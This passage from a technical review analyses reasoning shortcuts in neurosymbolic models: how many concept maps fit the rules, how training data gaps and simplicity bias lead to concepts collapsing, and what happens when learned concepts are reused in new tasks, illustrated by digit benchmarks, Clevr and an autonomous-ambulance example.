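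Labeling a single symbol would show which of the three readings is correct. The paper proves that choosing among k + 1 valid one-to-one maps with r values takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. Labeling every value on which the maps disagree is always enough. The lower bound can be too low, as in the Sudoku check, where it is six but eight labels are necessary because two digits can still be swapped after seven are labeled.

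There is probably no fast general test for such shortcuts. The paper proves that deciding whether the intended map is the only valid one-to-one map is coNP-complete. Anyone who finds a second map can verify it quickly, but no known method can efficiently rule one out in every case. Counting the maps is at least as hard.

#### Different kinds of values

The analysis above applies one permutation of values to all positions, which makes sense for digits but not for a scene with colors, shapes and materials. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* therefore also considers a separate permutation for each type of concept or for each position, depending on the architecture. A network shared between positions of the same type can only rename values the same way at all of them, whereas separate networks can rename values differently at each position.

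In the CLE4EVR benchmark, the rule tests whether two objects have the same color, shape and material, and ignores their size. With two colors, three shapes, two materials and three sizes, the paper finds 2! × 3! × 2! × 3! = 144 symmetries by permuting the values within each attribute. If each attribute has its own extractor, shared by the two objects, the extractors cannot merge colors, shapes or materials, because objects that differ would then count as matching. But they can map the three sizes in any of 3³ = 27 ways. Combined with the 2! × 3! × 2! = 24 permutations of the other attributes' values, this gives 648 correct maps. The 504 that are not symmetries collapse only sizes.

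The paper also tried applying the same permutation to all three attributes in the rule by numbering their values. Only two symmetries remained, and which shapes they exchanged depended on the order of the shapes in a configuration file. A count of symmetries is therefore informative only if the permutations match what the network can do.

Even with the right permutations, symmetries may account for few of the concept vectors that share an answer. In the Kandinsky benchmark, each picture shows three objects, and the answer is "yes" if two of them match in shape and color and the third has a different shape. 162 possible descriptions satisfy this rule. Permuting shapes and colors never turns a description in which objects 1 and 2 match into one in which objects 1 and 3 match. For 82% of pairs of valid descriptions, no such permutation turns one into the other. An unrestricted extractor could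 still confuse or merge any of the 162.

#### Uncertain names and lost distinctions

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* defines the confusion set for a single input as the orbit of the true concept vector, meaning all the vectors that the symmetries can put in its place. In the paper's main example, a network reads one digit from 0 to 5, and the rules report only whether it belongs to {0}, {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. These three groups are the orbits, and there are 1! × 2! × 3! = 12 symmetries. The paper treats maps that preserve the answer as reversible, so its symmetries leave out collapses. In total, 1 × 4 × 27 = 108 maps preserve the answer, and the 96 that are not symmetries merge digits.

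The orbits in this example happen to match the sets of digits that can merge. In the Sudoku check, however, all nine digits form one orbit because any of them can take any other's name, but no two can merge. In the parity task, the ten digits also form one orbit, but only digits of the same parity can merge. An orbit therefore shows which names are uncertain, but one has to check which values are interchangeable to find out which distinctions a model could lose.

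### Gaps in the training data

All the counts so far assume that every combination of concepts occurs in training. If a combination is missing, an unrestricted extractor can give it any output, as in the driving task when no image showed a pedestrian at a red light.

Gaps also affect shared extractors and can let them merge values that the rules distinguish. Suppose a model learns addition only from pairs with the sum 9. The condition is then a(9 − u) = 9 − a(u), so the network can read 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as any digits, and those choices determine how it reads 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. This allows 10⁵ = 100,000 maps, of which 10 × 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 3,840 are one-to-one. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* proves the general principle: a permutation of values is a symmetry of the whole task only if it is a symmetry for each answer separately. A single sum has many symmetries, but only the identity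 works for all 19 sums.

MNIST-EvenOdd, a benchmark that Marconato and colleagues used in 2023, has a less obvious gap. It trains a model on 16 of the 100 digit pairs, and each pair contains either two even digits or two odd ones. Ignoring the order, the pairs are:

- 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8
- 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9

If the network reads 4 as 4 + k, it must read 6 as 6 − k and 8 as 8 − k to keep the sums right, and then 0 as k and 2 as 2 + k. All these readings stay between 0 and 9 if k is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The odd digits can shift independently by j, which has the same six possible values: 1 and 3 move up by j, while 5, 7 and 9 move down by j. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 maps.

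Only two of the 36 are one-to-one. One is the identity, and the other has k = j = 5, which swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. The other 34 merge digits. With k = 1, for example, the network reads both 4 and 6 as 5. The rule for addition distinguishes 4 from 6, but no two training pairs differ only by having a 4 in place of a 6. The first proof still applies to whole pairs. The network merges (4, 6) with (6, 4), which have the same sum.

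Addition passes the test with equal objects, but these data contain no pair of equal digits, so the test gives no protection. Adding the right pair would help more than adding many others:

| Pairs in the training data for addition | Correct maps | One-to-one, including the identity | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the ten with the sum 9 | 100,000 | 3,840 | 96,160 |
| The 16 in MNIST-EvenOdd | 36 | 2 | 34 |
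| The same 16 and 0 + 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| The same 16 and 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pair 0 + 9 only forces the two shifts to be equal. The pair 0 + 1 requires k + (1 + j) = 1. Neither shift can be negative, so both must be zero.

Trained models do take these shortcuts. Networks that Marconato and colleagues trained with the Semantic Loss on MNIST-EvenOdd reached an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits. To get nearly every digit wrong, a network must shift both the even and the odd digits. Whether it renamed the digits or merged some of them depends on which permitted map it learned, which can't be determined from the score alone.

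Gaps in the training data can even reverse the relation between the two kinds of shortcut. In MNIST-Half, a benchmark with the digits 0 to 4, the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums fix the digits 0 and 1. The network can then read (2, 3, 4) correctly, or misread it as (3, 2, 3) or (4, 1, 2). The first misreading merges 2 with 4, and the second merges 3 with 1. The task therefore allows collapse without renaming, a combination that is impossible for a shared extractor with full support. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* reports the same numbers from a computer search: two shortcuts for MNIST-Half, neither of them one-to-one, and 35 for MNIST-EvenOdd, one of them one-to-one.

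The second proof also fails when data are missing, because a one-to-one shortcut is then not always a symmetry. In the earlier example, the only training pairs are 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, and the network reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. If it also reads 6 as 5 and 1 as 2, the map is one-to-one. Applying the map once preserves both sums, but applying it twice turns 4 + 5 into 1 + 5, which is 6 instead of 9.

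If the data has full support, rules with no symmetry except the identity allow no one-to-one shortcuts. If some combinations of concept values are missing, this is no longer guaranteed, and several valid maps can exist even when no permutation of values turns every valid map into another valid one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* calls finding conditions that guarantee a single valid map its most pressing open problem.

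## Why does training so often end in collapse?

Tasks that permit collapse usually have far more collapsed maps than one-to-one maps, so even choosing among them at random would usually produce a collapse. Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions, and a simple function merges concepts that it does not need to distinguish to get the answers right. Experiments support the second explanation for models that learn their rules along with their concepts, but the evidence is mixed for models that are given the rules.

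### Permitted, representable and reached

The rules and the training data determine which remappings give the right answers. The architecture determines which of these the network can represent. A shared extractor, for example, cannot read a 4 differently depending on the digit next to it. Optimization, the gradual adjustment of the network's weights, then reaches one of the maps that remain. As Marconato and colleagues note in their overview, research that counts shortcuts studies only the best-scoring solutions, so it does not predict which of them a training run will reach.

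Which solution training reaches is sometimes close to random. In a two-bit experiment in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), 11 of 20 networks swapped 0 and 1. The correct map and the swap are equally accurate and equally simple, so the outcome probably depended on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Longer training would not correct the swap. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that standard gradient training has no mechanism for escaping a shortcut, since the training score is already as good as it can be.

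### Misread digits in sums and products

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* tests architecture and optimization separately. Its experiments train networks on the sum or the product of two handwritten digits, with ten random seeds per task and 6,000 random training pairs per run. They measure single misreadings that leave the answer right, such as reading 0 × 3 as 0 × 8. They cannot produce a systematic collapse, because with all digit pairs in the training data, neither task permits any remapping except the identity.

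Each network read the same 2,000 new pairs. The ten networks trained on sums made no such misreading in 20,000 attempts. The ten trained on products made 94, all on pairs whose product is 0. The training loss explains why. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the network gives to "this digit is 0", the probability of the answer 0 is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

When the correct product is 0 and the network assigns probability p₁ = 0.99 to the first digit being 0, the predicted probability of the correct product is at least 0.99, whatever the network predicts for the second digit. Training therefore hardly corrects the second digit. For any other product, a misreading preserves the answer only if both digits change in a matching way, as when 3 × 4 is misread as 2 × 6.

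In the next experiment, each position had its own network, which allows more remappings than a shared one. These networks made 101 such misreadings on products, again all where the product was 0, and one on sums, where 2 + 7 became 7 + 2. In another experiment, with 7 taking the role of zero in the multiplication rule, all 33 misreadings occurred where the answer was 7. The rule therefore determined where the errors occurred, and using separate networks made no clear difference.

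To isolate the effect of optimization, the paper calculated how many harmless misreadings would occur if each network made its usual errors independently on the two digits. This gives 6.2 per seed, almost all at product 0. The trained networks made 9.4 per seed, and the count was higher than calculated for every seed. The paper attributes the excess to optimization, but the result shows only that the errors do not follow this simple model.

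Of the 92 nonzero digits that the shared networks misread in these cases, 26 were read as 0, compared with the roughly 10 we would expect if all nine wrong digits were equally likely. This could reflect a slight bias toward one value, or some digits may look more like a 0 than like other digits.

### How far trained models collapse

Bortolotti and colleagues studied tasks that do permit systematic collapse. They compared six models, all trained without concept labels:

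- DeepProbLog is the only one with given rules.
- The concept bottleneck model learns a simple formula from concepts to answers.
- Deep Symbolic Learning (DSL) learns a truth table and uses fuzzy logic.
- DPL* is a version of DSL with probabilistic logic.
- bears* combines several concept extractors with one learned truth table.
- SENN, a self-explaining neural network, uses a second network to decide how much each concept counts for each input.

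Every model applied the same extractor to both digits. Before scoring the concepts, Bortolotti and colleagues matched the learned values to the true ones as well as possible, so a model that had only renamed its digits would score close to 1. The table gives averages over five runs. A collapse score of 0.80 means a model never outputs eight of the ten digit values.

| Model | Addition: answer F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Sum parity: answer F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
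|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| DSL | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| DPL* | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| bears* | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

No model collapsed on addition, which permits no shortcut here. On sum parity, DSL and DPL* kept only two digit values. Their concept F1 of 0.07 is what one would expect if one value stood for all even digits and the other for all odd digits. After matching, each value would be right for one of its five digits, giving that digit an F1 of 1/3, and the other eight digits would score 0. The rules they learned did about as well as guessing on the true digits, because a model that uses two values trains only 4 of the 100 entries in its truth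 table.

Bortolotti and colleagues also used Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, and BDD-OIA, the driving benchmark with 21 concepts.

| Task | Model | Answer F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clevr | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Clevr | Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Clevr | DPL* | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
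| BDD-OIA | Concept bottleneck | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

Under the Clevr rules, only two of the eight colors, blue and yellow, ever affect the answer, so a model can merge the other six. DeepProbLog is given the rules, yet it collapsed as much as DPL* on Clevr and far more than the concept bottleneck on BDD-OIA, a driving task. Bortolotti and colleagues suspect that the concept bottleneck's low collapse score on BDD-OIA reflects incomplete learning, since its answers were also weak.

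### Simple maps or numerous maps?

Bortolotti and colleagues explain these results by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest function that fits the data. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) expresses the idea in terms of probability, treating the less complicated of two solutions that fit equally well as more likely. For sum parity, a network only has to separate even digits from odd ones, and telling all ten apart takes more work without improving its answers. Simplicity bias also does not favor the correct names over a one-to-one renaming of the digits, because both require the same number of distinctions.

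The rival explanation does not assume a preference for simplicity. On sum parity with given rules, 99.85% of the permitted maps are collapses, so a random choice would almost always produce one. But the two explanations predict different degrees of collapse. A randomly chosen permitted map uses 6.7 of the ten digit values on average, for a collapse score of 0.33, while the simplest map uses two, for a score of 0.80. Bortolotti and colleagues do not give the random baseline, but it follows from the rules.

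DeepProbLog's score of 0.36 is close to the random baseline, but this is not clear evidence of random choice. If each digit had one fixed output and the model used 6.4 values, matching would make 64% of the digits correct. Only 47% were correct, so some digits must have had different outputs in different images. The collapse score counts a value as used even if the model outputs it only once, so it may understate how much the model merged.

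DSL and DPL* need a different baseline because they also learn the truth table. When an extractor uses only two digit values, the other 96 table entries can contain anything, so a single collapsed extractor fits 2⁹⁶ different tables. A one-to-one extractor fits exactly one. If every correct combination of extractor and table were equally likely, the average collapse score would be 0.68, and about 8% of models would use only two values. DPL* had almost no variation around 0.80, which implies two values in all five runs. Random choice would produce that result with a probability of about 1 in 290,000. A preference for simple maps explains the result, but the number of maps alone does not.

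Learning the rules may explain why these models collapsed more than DeepProbLog on sum parity. DSL used the same optimizer as DeepProbLog and the same weight decay, a penalty on large weights that can favor simple functions. DPL* used probabilistic logic, as DeepProbLog does, so fuzzy logic is not the cause either. But the network architectures and batch sizes also differed. On Clevr, the models that learned their rules did not collapse more than DeepProbLog. DPL* had the same collapse score, and the concept bottleneck had a lower one.

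A better test would keep the task, and therefore the permitted maps, fixed and change only the strength of the simplicity bias. None of the experiments above does this. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that the bias depends heavily on the activation function, the simple operation that each unit of a network applies to its input. Researchers could therefore train the same model with different activation functions, record the complete map from each of many runs, and compare the maps with the random baseline. If collapse depends only on how many maps there are, the activation function should make no difference.

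The two explanations may overlap. Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same map, and simple maps may have more such settings. A collapsed map could then be rare among the possible maps but common among trained networks. A related problem arises outside neural-symbolic models. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) studies networks that learn by comparing examples and connects their collapse to solutions with the smallest possible weights, but it leaves open whether ordinary gradient training tends toward such solutions.

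### Why SENN is different

SENN's collapse score on sum parity is 0.01, but its concept F1 is only 0.49. If it had only renamed the digits, its F1 after matching would be close to 1.

SENN uses all ten digit values, so if it gave every image of a digit the same output, the map from digits to outputs would be one-to-one and the matching step would correct it. The low F1 therefore means that SENN gives different outputs to images of the same digit. Since there are no spare values, some outputs must also stand for more than one digit, so SENN has lost distinctions between digits even though its collapse score is almost zero.

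SENN's design is a likely reason. The network that weighs the concepts also takes the image as input, so it can compute the parity itself and choose weights that give the right answer for almost any concept values. Training then puts little pressure on the model to merge the digits or to identify them correctly. The results on addition fit this account. SENN's concept F1 was 0.80, against 0.99 for DeepProbLog, even though addition permits no shortcut when the answer depends only on the concepts.

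In the main text, Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the result to SENN's flexible rules and discount its reconstruction penalty, which increases when the model rebuilds the image less accurately. In the appendix, they suggest that both contributed. They did not test SENN without the penalty, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Early training

The final maps do not show how a collapse begins, but the training loss suggests one route. Suppose a model with given rules has recognized the first digit as odd, and the right answer is that the sum is odd. The second digit must then be even. Let P be the total probability that the network gives to the five even values, and pⱼ the probability of one of them. The loss is −log P, and its gradient raises the network's score for value j in proportion to

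pⱼ (1/P − 1).

If P is 0.5 and the network gives the value 4 a probability of 0.20 and the value 8 a probability of 0.05, the push toward 4 is four times as strong as the push toward 8. The value that is ahead gains the most, until P reaches 1 and the push disappears.

An untrained network tends to respond similarly to all images. If the value 4 starts slightly ahead for every even digit, training can widen that lead until 4 becomes their common output. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) gives some support for the first part of this explanation, finding that networks first learn a constant response that ignores the input and only later learn more complex functions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise connects simplicity bias with how quickly a network can learn different solutions. But DeepProbLog uses exactly this loss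 and did not reduce its digits to two values, so a small early lead cannot be the whole explanation.

Many models also predict each concept independently. According to van Krieken and colleagues, earlier work proved that this creates separate minima in the loss, with no path of equally good solutions between them, and pushes models toward definite outputs. In the two-bit task, as in the driving task, an independent model cannot spread its probability evenly over the concept vectors that fit the answer. Van Krieken and colleagues overcame this with a network that predicts the pair jointly and a loss that rewards equal probabilities for all pairs consistent with the answer. They note that even these more flexible networks tend toward definite outputs under ordinary training.

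Independence can therefore explain why a model commits to one map without evidence, but not why that map is a collapse. On sum parity, an independent model doesn't have to commit to one map, because it can spread its probability over all five values of the right parity and still predict the answer with certainty.

The mix of training examples may affect collapse even when the permitted maps stay the same. Bortolotti and colleagues also trained DeepProbLog on sum parity without any pairs in which an even digit comes first and an odd digit second. Removing these pairs does not change the permitted maps, because order does not affect a sum, but the collapse score fell from 0.36 to 0.08 and concept F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.59. The difference may partly be due to chance, since there were five runs per condition, and the paper does not discuss it.

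Pretrained networks do not reliably prevent collapse, though they could in principle reduce it because they already respond differently to different objects when training on the answers begins. In the driving experiment, DeepProbLog used image features extracted by pretrained networks and still had a collapse score of 0.88. The collapse might have been even worse without pretraining, but Bortolotti and colleagues did not test this.

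## What happens when the learned concepts are reused in another task?

A model that has renamed its concepts usually makes mistakes when someone reuses its extractor with new rules, but correcting the names repairs it completely. A collapsed model may be impossible to repair, because no later step that uses only the concepts can recover a lost distinction. The damage depends on whether the new rules need a distinction that the old ones ignored.

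### Three ways to reuse an extractor

Let t be the rules of the new task, so that t(g) is the right answer for the true concept vector g. In zero-shot reuse, an engineer applies t directly to the extractor's outputs, without new training or annotation. All answers are correct if

t(α(g)) = t(g) for every g that occurs in the new task.

This is the condition for a reasoning shortcut, with the new rules t in place of the old rules β. If α is one-to-one and the new task contains every concept vector, the condition holds exactly when α is a symmetry of the new rules. For example, a model that swaps pedestrians and red lights can still count how many of the two are present, because the swap doesn't change the count, but it can't report whether there is a pedestrian.

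Relabelling a model before reuse means comparing its outputs on a few inputs with their annotations and writing a table that translates outputs into true concepts. If α is one-to-one, the complete table is the inverse map α⁻¹. The relabelled model is then correct in every task, even if the remapping is entangled, because t(α⁻¹(α(g))) = t(g) for any rules t. However, α must be one-to-one on all the vectors in the new task, including any that were missing from the original training data.

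Retraining changes the extractor itself, using inputs and answers from the new task. It can restore a lost distinction because the extractor learns from the images again. But someone has to collect the new answers, and the new task may permit shortcuts of its own. The same three options exist for agents trained by reward.

The kind of shortcut a model learns affects how many other rules its concepts work for. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible yes-or-no rules for the two concepts of the driving task. The model that swaps the concepts is correct under 8 of them without relabelling and under all 16 with it. The model that outputs "red light" for every stop is correct only under the 4 rules that give the same answer for all three reasons to stop, and relabelling adds none.

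A renaming causes no errors in a new task if it is a symmetry of that task's rules, so some published statements about reuse are too broad. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* says that "everything downstream of the concept is compromised" once a model confuses pedestrians with red lights, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* predicts systematic errors at test time whenever the learned mapping differs from the intended one. Marconato and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model with the correct concepts carries over easily to other tasks that use them. Without relabelling, only the identity map guarantees this for every task, since any other map gives wrong answers when the task is to output the concepts themselves.

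### The lowest possible error

Suppose that an engineer may replace the new rules with any function of the concept outputs. This could be a handwritten table or a second neural network trained on millions of examples. For each output c, the function can give only one answer, so the best choice is the answer that is most often right for that output. If G is the true concept vector of a randomly chosen input, the lowest possible error is

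1 − Σ_c max_y P(α(G) = c, t(G) = y).

The sum is over all outputs c, and y ranges over the possible answers. The probability is the share of inputs with output c and right answer y. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error of predicting t(G) from α(G).

If α is one-to-one, each output comes from a single concept vector, so it has a single right answer and the minimum is zero. After a collapse, the minimum is above zero exactly when two merged vectors both occur in the new task and need different answers.

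Even a small collapse can cause many errors in a new task. Suppose an extractor reads 0 and 2 as the same digit and all other digits correctly, and the new task is to add two digits, each equally likely to take any value. In 32 of the 100 pairs, exactly one digit is a 0 or a 2. Two sums are then possible, and any fixed choice is wrong for half of these pairs. In another four pairs, both digits are a 0 or a 2. Their sums are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the best answer is 2, which is wrong twice. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 18%.

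If the extractor also passes on its probabilities, c stands for the whole list of them, and the lowest possible error may be smaller.

### From parity to sums

An engineer might take an extractor that has learned digits only from whether the sum of two digits is even and reuse it to calculate the full sum, in a task where all 100 pairs of digits are equally common.

Suppose first that the extractor has swapped 0 with 2, 4 with 6, 1 with 3 and 5 with 7. Each swap preserves parity, so the model was perfect on its original task. It now reads 0, 1, 4 and 5 as two too high, reads 2, 3, 6 and 7 as two too low, and reads only 8 and 9 correctly. The sum is right if both digits are right or if the two errors cancel, which has a probability of

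0.2² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36.

The model therefore scores 36% before relabelling and 100% after. Nine annotated digits are enough to write the table, because the tenth follows by elimination.

Now suppose that the extractor has collapsed the digits to their parity and outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The sum of its outputs is at most 2 and is right only for the four pairs of zeros and ones, so it scores 4%. The best table gives 8 for two even digits, 10 for two odd digits and 9 for one of each. Each of these sums is right for one in five of the pairs it covers, so the table scores 20%. More training data for the table cannot raise this score. In the experiments on sum parity described above, DSL and DPL* also used only two distinct digit values.

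The results differ for other new tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over the 100 pairs and, for comparison, the percentage from always giving the best single answer.

| New task | Renamed model, at once | Renamed model, relabelled | Collapsed model, at once | Collapsed model, best possible | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
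| Are the two digits equal? | 100 | 100 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Is the first digit larger? | 84 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| What is the sum? | 36 | 100 | 4 | 20 | 10 |

The renamed model can compare digits for equality without any correction, because a one-to-one map never gives two different digits the same label. The collapsed model scores 90% on this task, no better than a program that always answers "no". Collapsed concepts can still work for some new tasks, and these would be perfect for deciding whether the first digit is odd, which wasn't part of the original task.

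### The ambulance

The best-known example of reuse is an autonomous ambulance. In the 2023 version by Marconato and colleagues, a model trained on the ordinary traffic rule classifies pedestrians as red lights, and the ambulance then reuses the model's concepts under a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. In the overview by Marconato and colleagues, the new rule lets the ambulance proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street.

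The table shows the results of applying this emergency rule directly to the outputs of three faulty models. All three make perfect predictions under the ordinary rule. One swaps the concepts, one outputs only "red light" for every stop, and one outputs only "pedestrian" for every stop.

| Red light in the image | Pedestrian in the image | Right answer | Concepts swapped | Merged as "red light" | Merged as "pedestrian" |
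|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | go | go | go | go |
| 0 | 1 | stop | go | go | stop |
| 1 | 0 | go | stop | go | stop |
| 1 | 1 | stop | stop | go | stop |

The ambulance with swapped concepts waits at a red light when the road is clear. It drives on when a pedestrian is crossing and the light is not red, which can kill someone if nobody checks the concept names. Its extractor has lost no information, so exchanging the two names would make it correct in all four combinations of light and pedestrian.

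The model that merges everything as "red light" is worse, since it ignores every pedestrian. Relabelling can make this model safe, but not useful. The merged output covers two cases that require a stop and one that does not, so if the cases are equally common, the most accurate relabelling maps it to "stop". The ambulance then waits at every red light, and one answer in four is still wrong.

The model that merges everything into "pedestrian" behaves this way from the start and never drives towards a pedestrian, although it has lost as much information as the other collapsed model. A pure renaming can therefore be more dangerous than a collapse if nobody checks the names.

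### Testing old concepts under new rules

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* tests the ambulance case in an experiment. It uses SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated traffic scenes with the same concepts and actions as the real driving benchmark BDD-OIA. It trains models under the ordinary traffic rules and then tests them under the emergency rules. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, averaged over ten runs.

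| Model | Answer F1, ordinary rules | Answer F1, emergency rules | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Network based on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Only DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks have written rules that an engineer can replace, so they are the clearest test of zero-shot reuse. Their scores fell by 0.18 and 0.10, respectively. The ordinary network's score fell far more, but that result is not evidence about concept reuse because the network derives actions directly from images and has no place to insert a new rule. The result for the network based on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, is not evidence about concept reuse either.

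The first two models have high collapse scores, so lost distinctions probably caused some of the errors. Wrong names could have caused others. A score after relabelling would separate the two effects, but the published results for this test do not include one.

In a 2023 arithmetic experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on only three combinations of digits (0 with 1, 0 with 2, and 1 with 3). When the answers are the sums, there is exactly one shortcut, which reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, and so merges 0 with 2. Networks trained on these sums with the Semantic Loss reached an F1 score of 99.5 out of 100 for the answers and 0.0 for the digits.

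Marconato and colleagues expected shortcuts from addition to fail at multiplication. Their experiment does not test this directly, because it compares models trained on sums, products or both, and never transfers an extractor from one task to the other. Calculation shows that the shortcut above gets only two of the 16 possible products of the digits 0 to 3 right, 0 × 1 and 1 × 0. The best possible table gets 11 right, or 69%.

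Transfer in the opposite direction would also cause problems. In these data, products give no information about the digit 2, because 0 × 2 is 0 whatever the network reads in place of the 2. After training on products alone, the models with the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never read a 2 correctly. Their concept scores were still 76.1 and 78.1, which would look acceptable until a new task required reading a 2.

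The same can happen with a single image. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a network trained with Scallop, a neural-symbolic programming language, that misjudged the size of an object in a scene. The answer was still right because the program ignored that object. Another question about the same scene could have exposed the mistake. The paper concludes that the learned concepts depend heavily on the program used in training.

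### Learning one task after another

In continual learning, a model cannot keep all the data from earlier tasks, so most methods store a small sample and repeat it during later training. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, tested what this does to the concepts of DeepProbLog. They compared several methods, including:

- Dark experience replay (DER) stores old examples together with the answers the model gave at the time, and trains the model to keep giving them.
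- COOL, their own method, also repeats the model's earlier concept predictions. It is meant for use with a few examples whose concepts a person has annotated.

One series of nine addition tasks was free of shortcuts. The first task had the sums 0 and 1, the next had 2 and 3, and so on up to 16 and 17. Without concept annotations, DER ended with 68.3% correct answers and 81.3% correct digits over all nine tasks, compared with 71.9% and 84.5% for COOL. Simple training without repetition ended with about 7% on both measures. When the data determine the digits, repeating old answers is enough to preserve most of the concepts.

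Two other series permitted shortcuts. The table shows the results, in percentages, when 1% of the training examples had concept annotations (about 30 per task for the digits and 12 for the objects).

| Series | Method | Right answers, trained tasks | Right concepts | Right answers, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even digits, then odd digits | DER | 76.2 | 49.3 | 7.3 |
| Even digits, then odd digits | COOL | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
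| Five pairs of shapes and colors | DER | 73.3 | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| Five pairs of shapes and colors | COOL | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

On the digits, DER gave more correct answers than COOL in the trained tasks but failed almost completely on new combinations. Choosing a method by its accuracy in the trained tasks would have meant choosing DER, even though its concepts were worse.

#### A renaming that turns into a collapse

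In the digit series, a renaming that looks harmless can become a collapse. The first task contains the same four sums of even digits as MNIST-EvenOdd (0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8), so a network can again map 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. This map is one-to-one, so relabelling could correct it at this stage.

The second task contains all sums of two odd digits, including pairs of equal digits, which force the network to classify every odd digit correctly. If it still classifies the even digits as it did after the first task, it gives the same output to both digits in each of these pairs: 0 and 5, 2 and 7, 4 and 9, 6 and 1, and 8 and 3. Relabelling between the two tasks would have left a separate output free for each odd digit, but relabelling after the second task cannot separate digits that already share an output.

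Marconato and colleagues found that DER and similar methods often learned this map. They suggest that it starts when the model misreads a handwritten 4 as a similar-looking 9, which then determines how it reads the other even digits. Annotations did not prevent this, because the model learned good concepts in one task and lost them while training on the next.

The scores fit this explanation closely. The map gets exactly half of the digits right, and DER got 49.3%. The test with new combinations uses sums of an even and an odd digit, which the map always gets wrong by 5, and sums of even digits that were missing from training. Of all these sums, the map gets only 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 right. If all the new pairs are equally common in both orders, it scores 4 out of 67, or 6%, close to the observed 7.3%. Over all 100 pairs of digits, it would score 37% before relabelling and at most 50% after.

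#### Shapes and colors

In the object series, each image shows two objects, and the model has to decide whether they have the same shape, the same color, both or neither. Each of the five tasks introduces two new shapes and two new colors. As with the digit comparison above, a model that had only renamed its shapes and colors would answer every new combination correctly.

The training data allow collapse. Forcing a network to distinguish ten shapes would require examples of all 45 possible pairs of different shapes, but the five tasks contain only five such pairs. A network can therefore use the same two shape outputs and the same two color outputs in every task.

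The test with new combinations contains only objects that differ in both shape and color. If a network assigned its two outputs at random in each task, two objects from different tasks would get different shape outputs and different color outputs, each half of the time. The network would then be right in 25% of cases, and DER scored 24.9%. Random guessing among the four possible answers also gives 25%, so the score alone does not prove that DER assigned its outputs this way. But for most of its errors, DER must have reported a match in shape or color that did not exist, so wrong names cannot explain the failure.

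### Do lost distinctions survive inside the network?

The lowest possible error applies to programs that receive only the concept outputs. The hidden layers, which hold the network's intermediate results, may contain more information. In the digit network that Marconato and colleagues used, the last hidden layer has 2,304 numbers, and a single linear step turns them into scores for the ten digits. This step merges 4 with 8 if it gives both digits their highest score at the same output, even if the 2,304 numbers behind the scores differ. If they do differ, an engineer could replace the last step and train the new one on a few annotated digits, which would take much less work than retraining the whole network.

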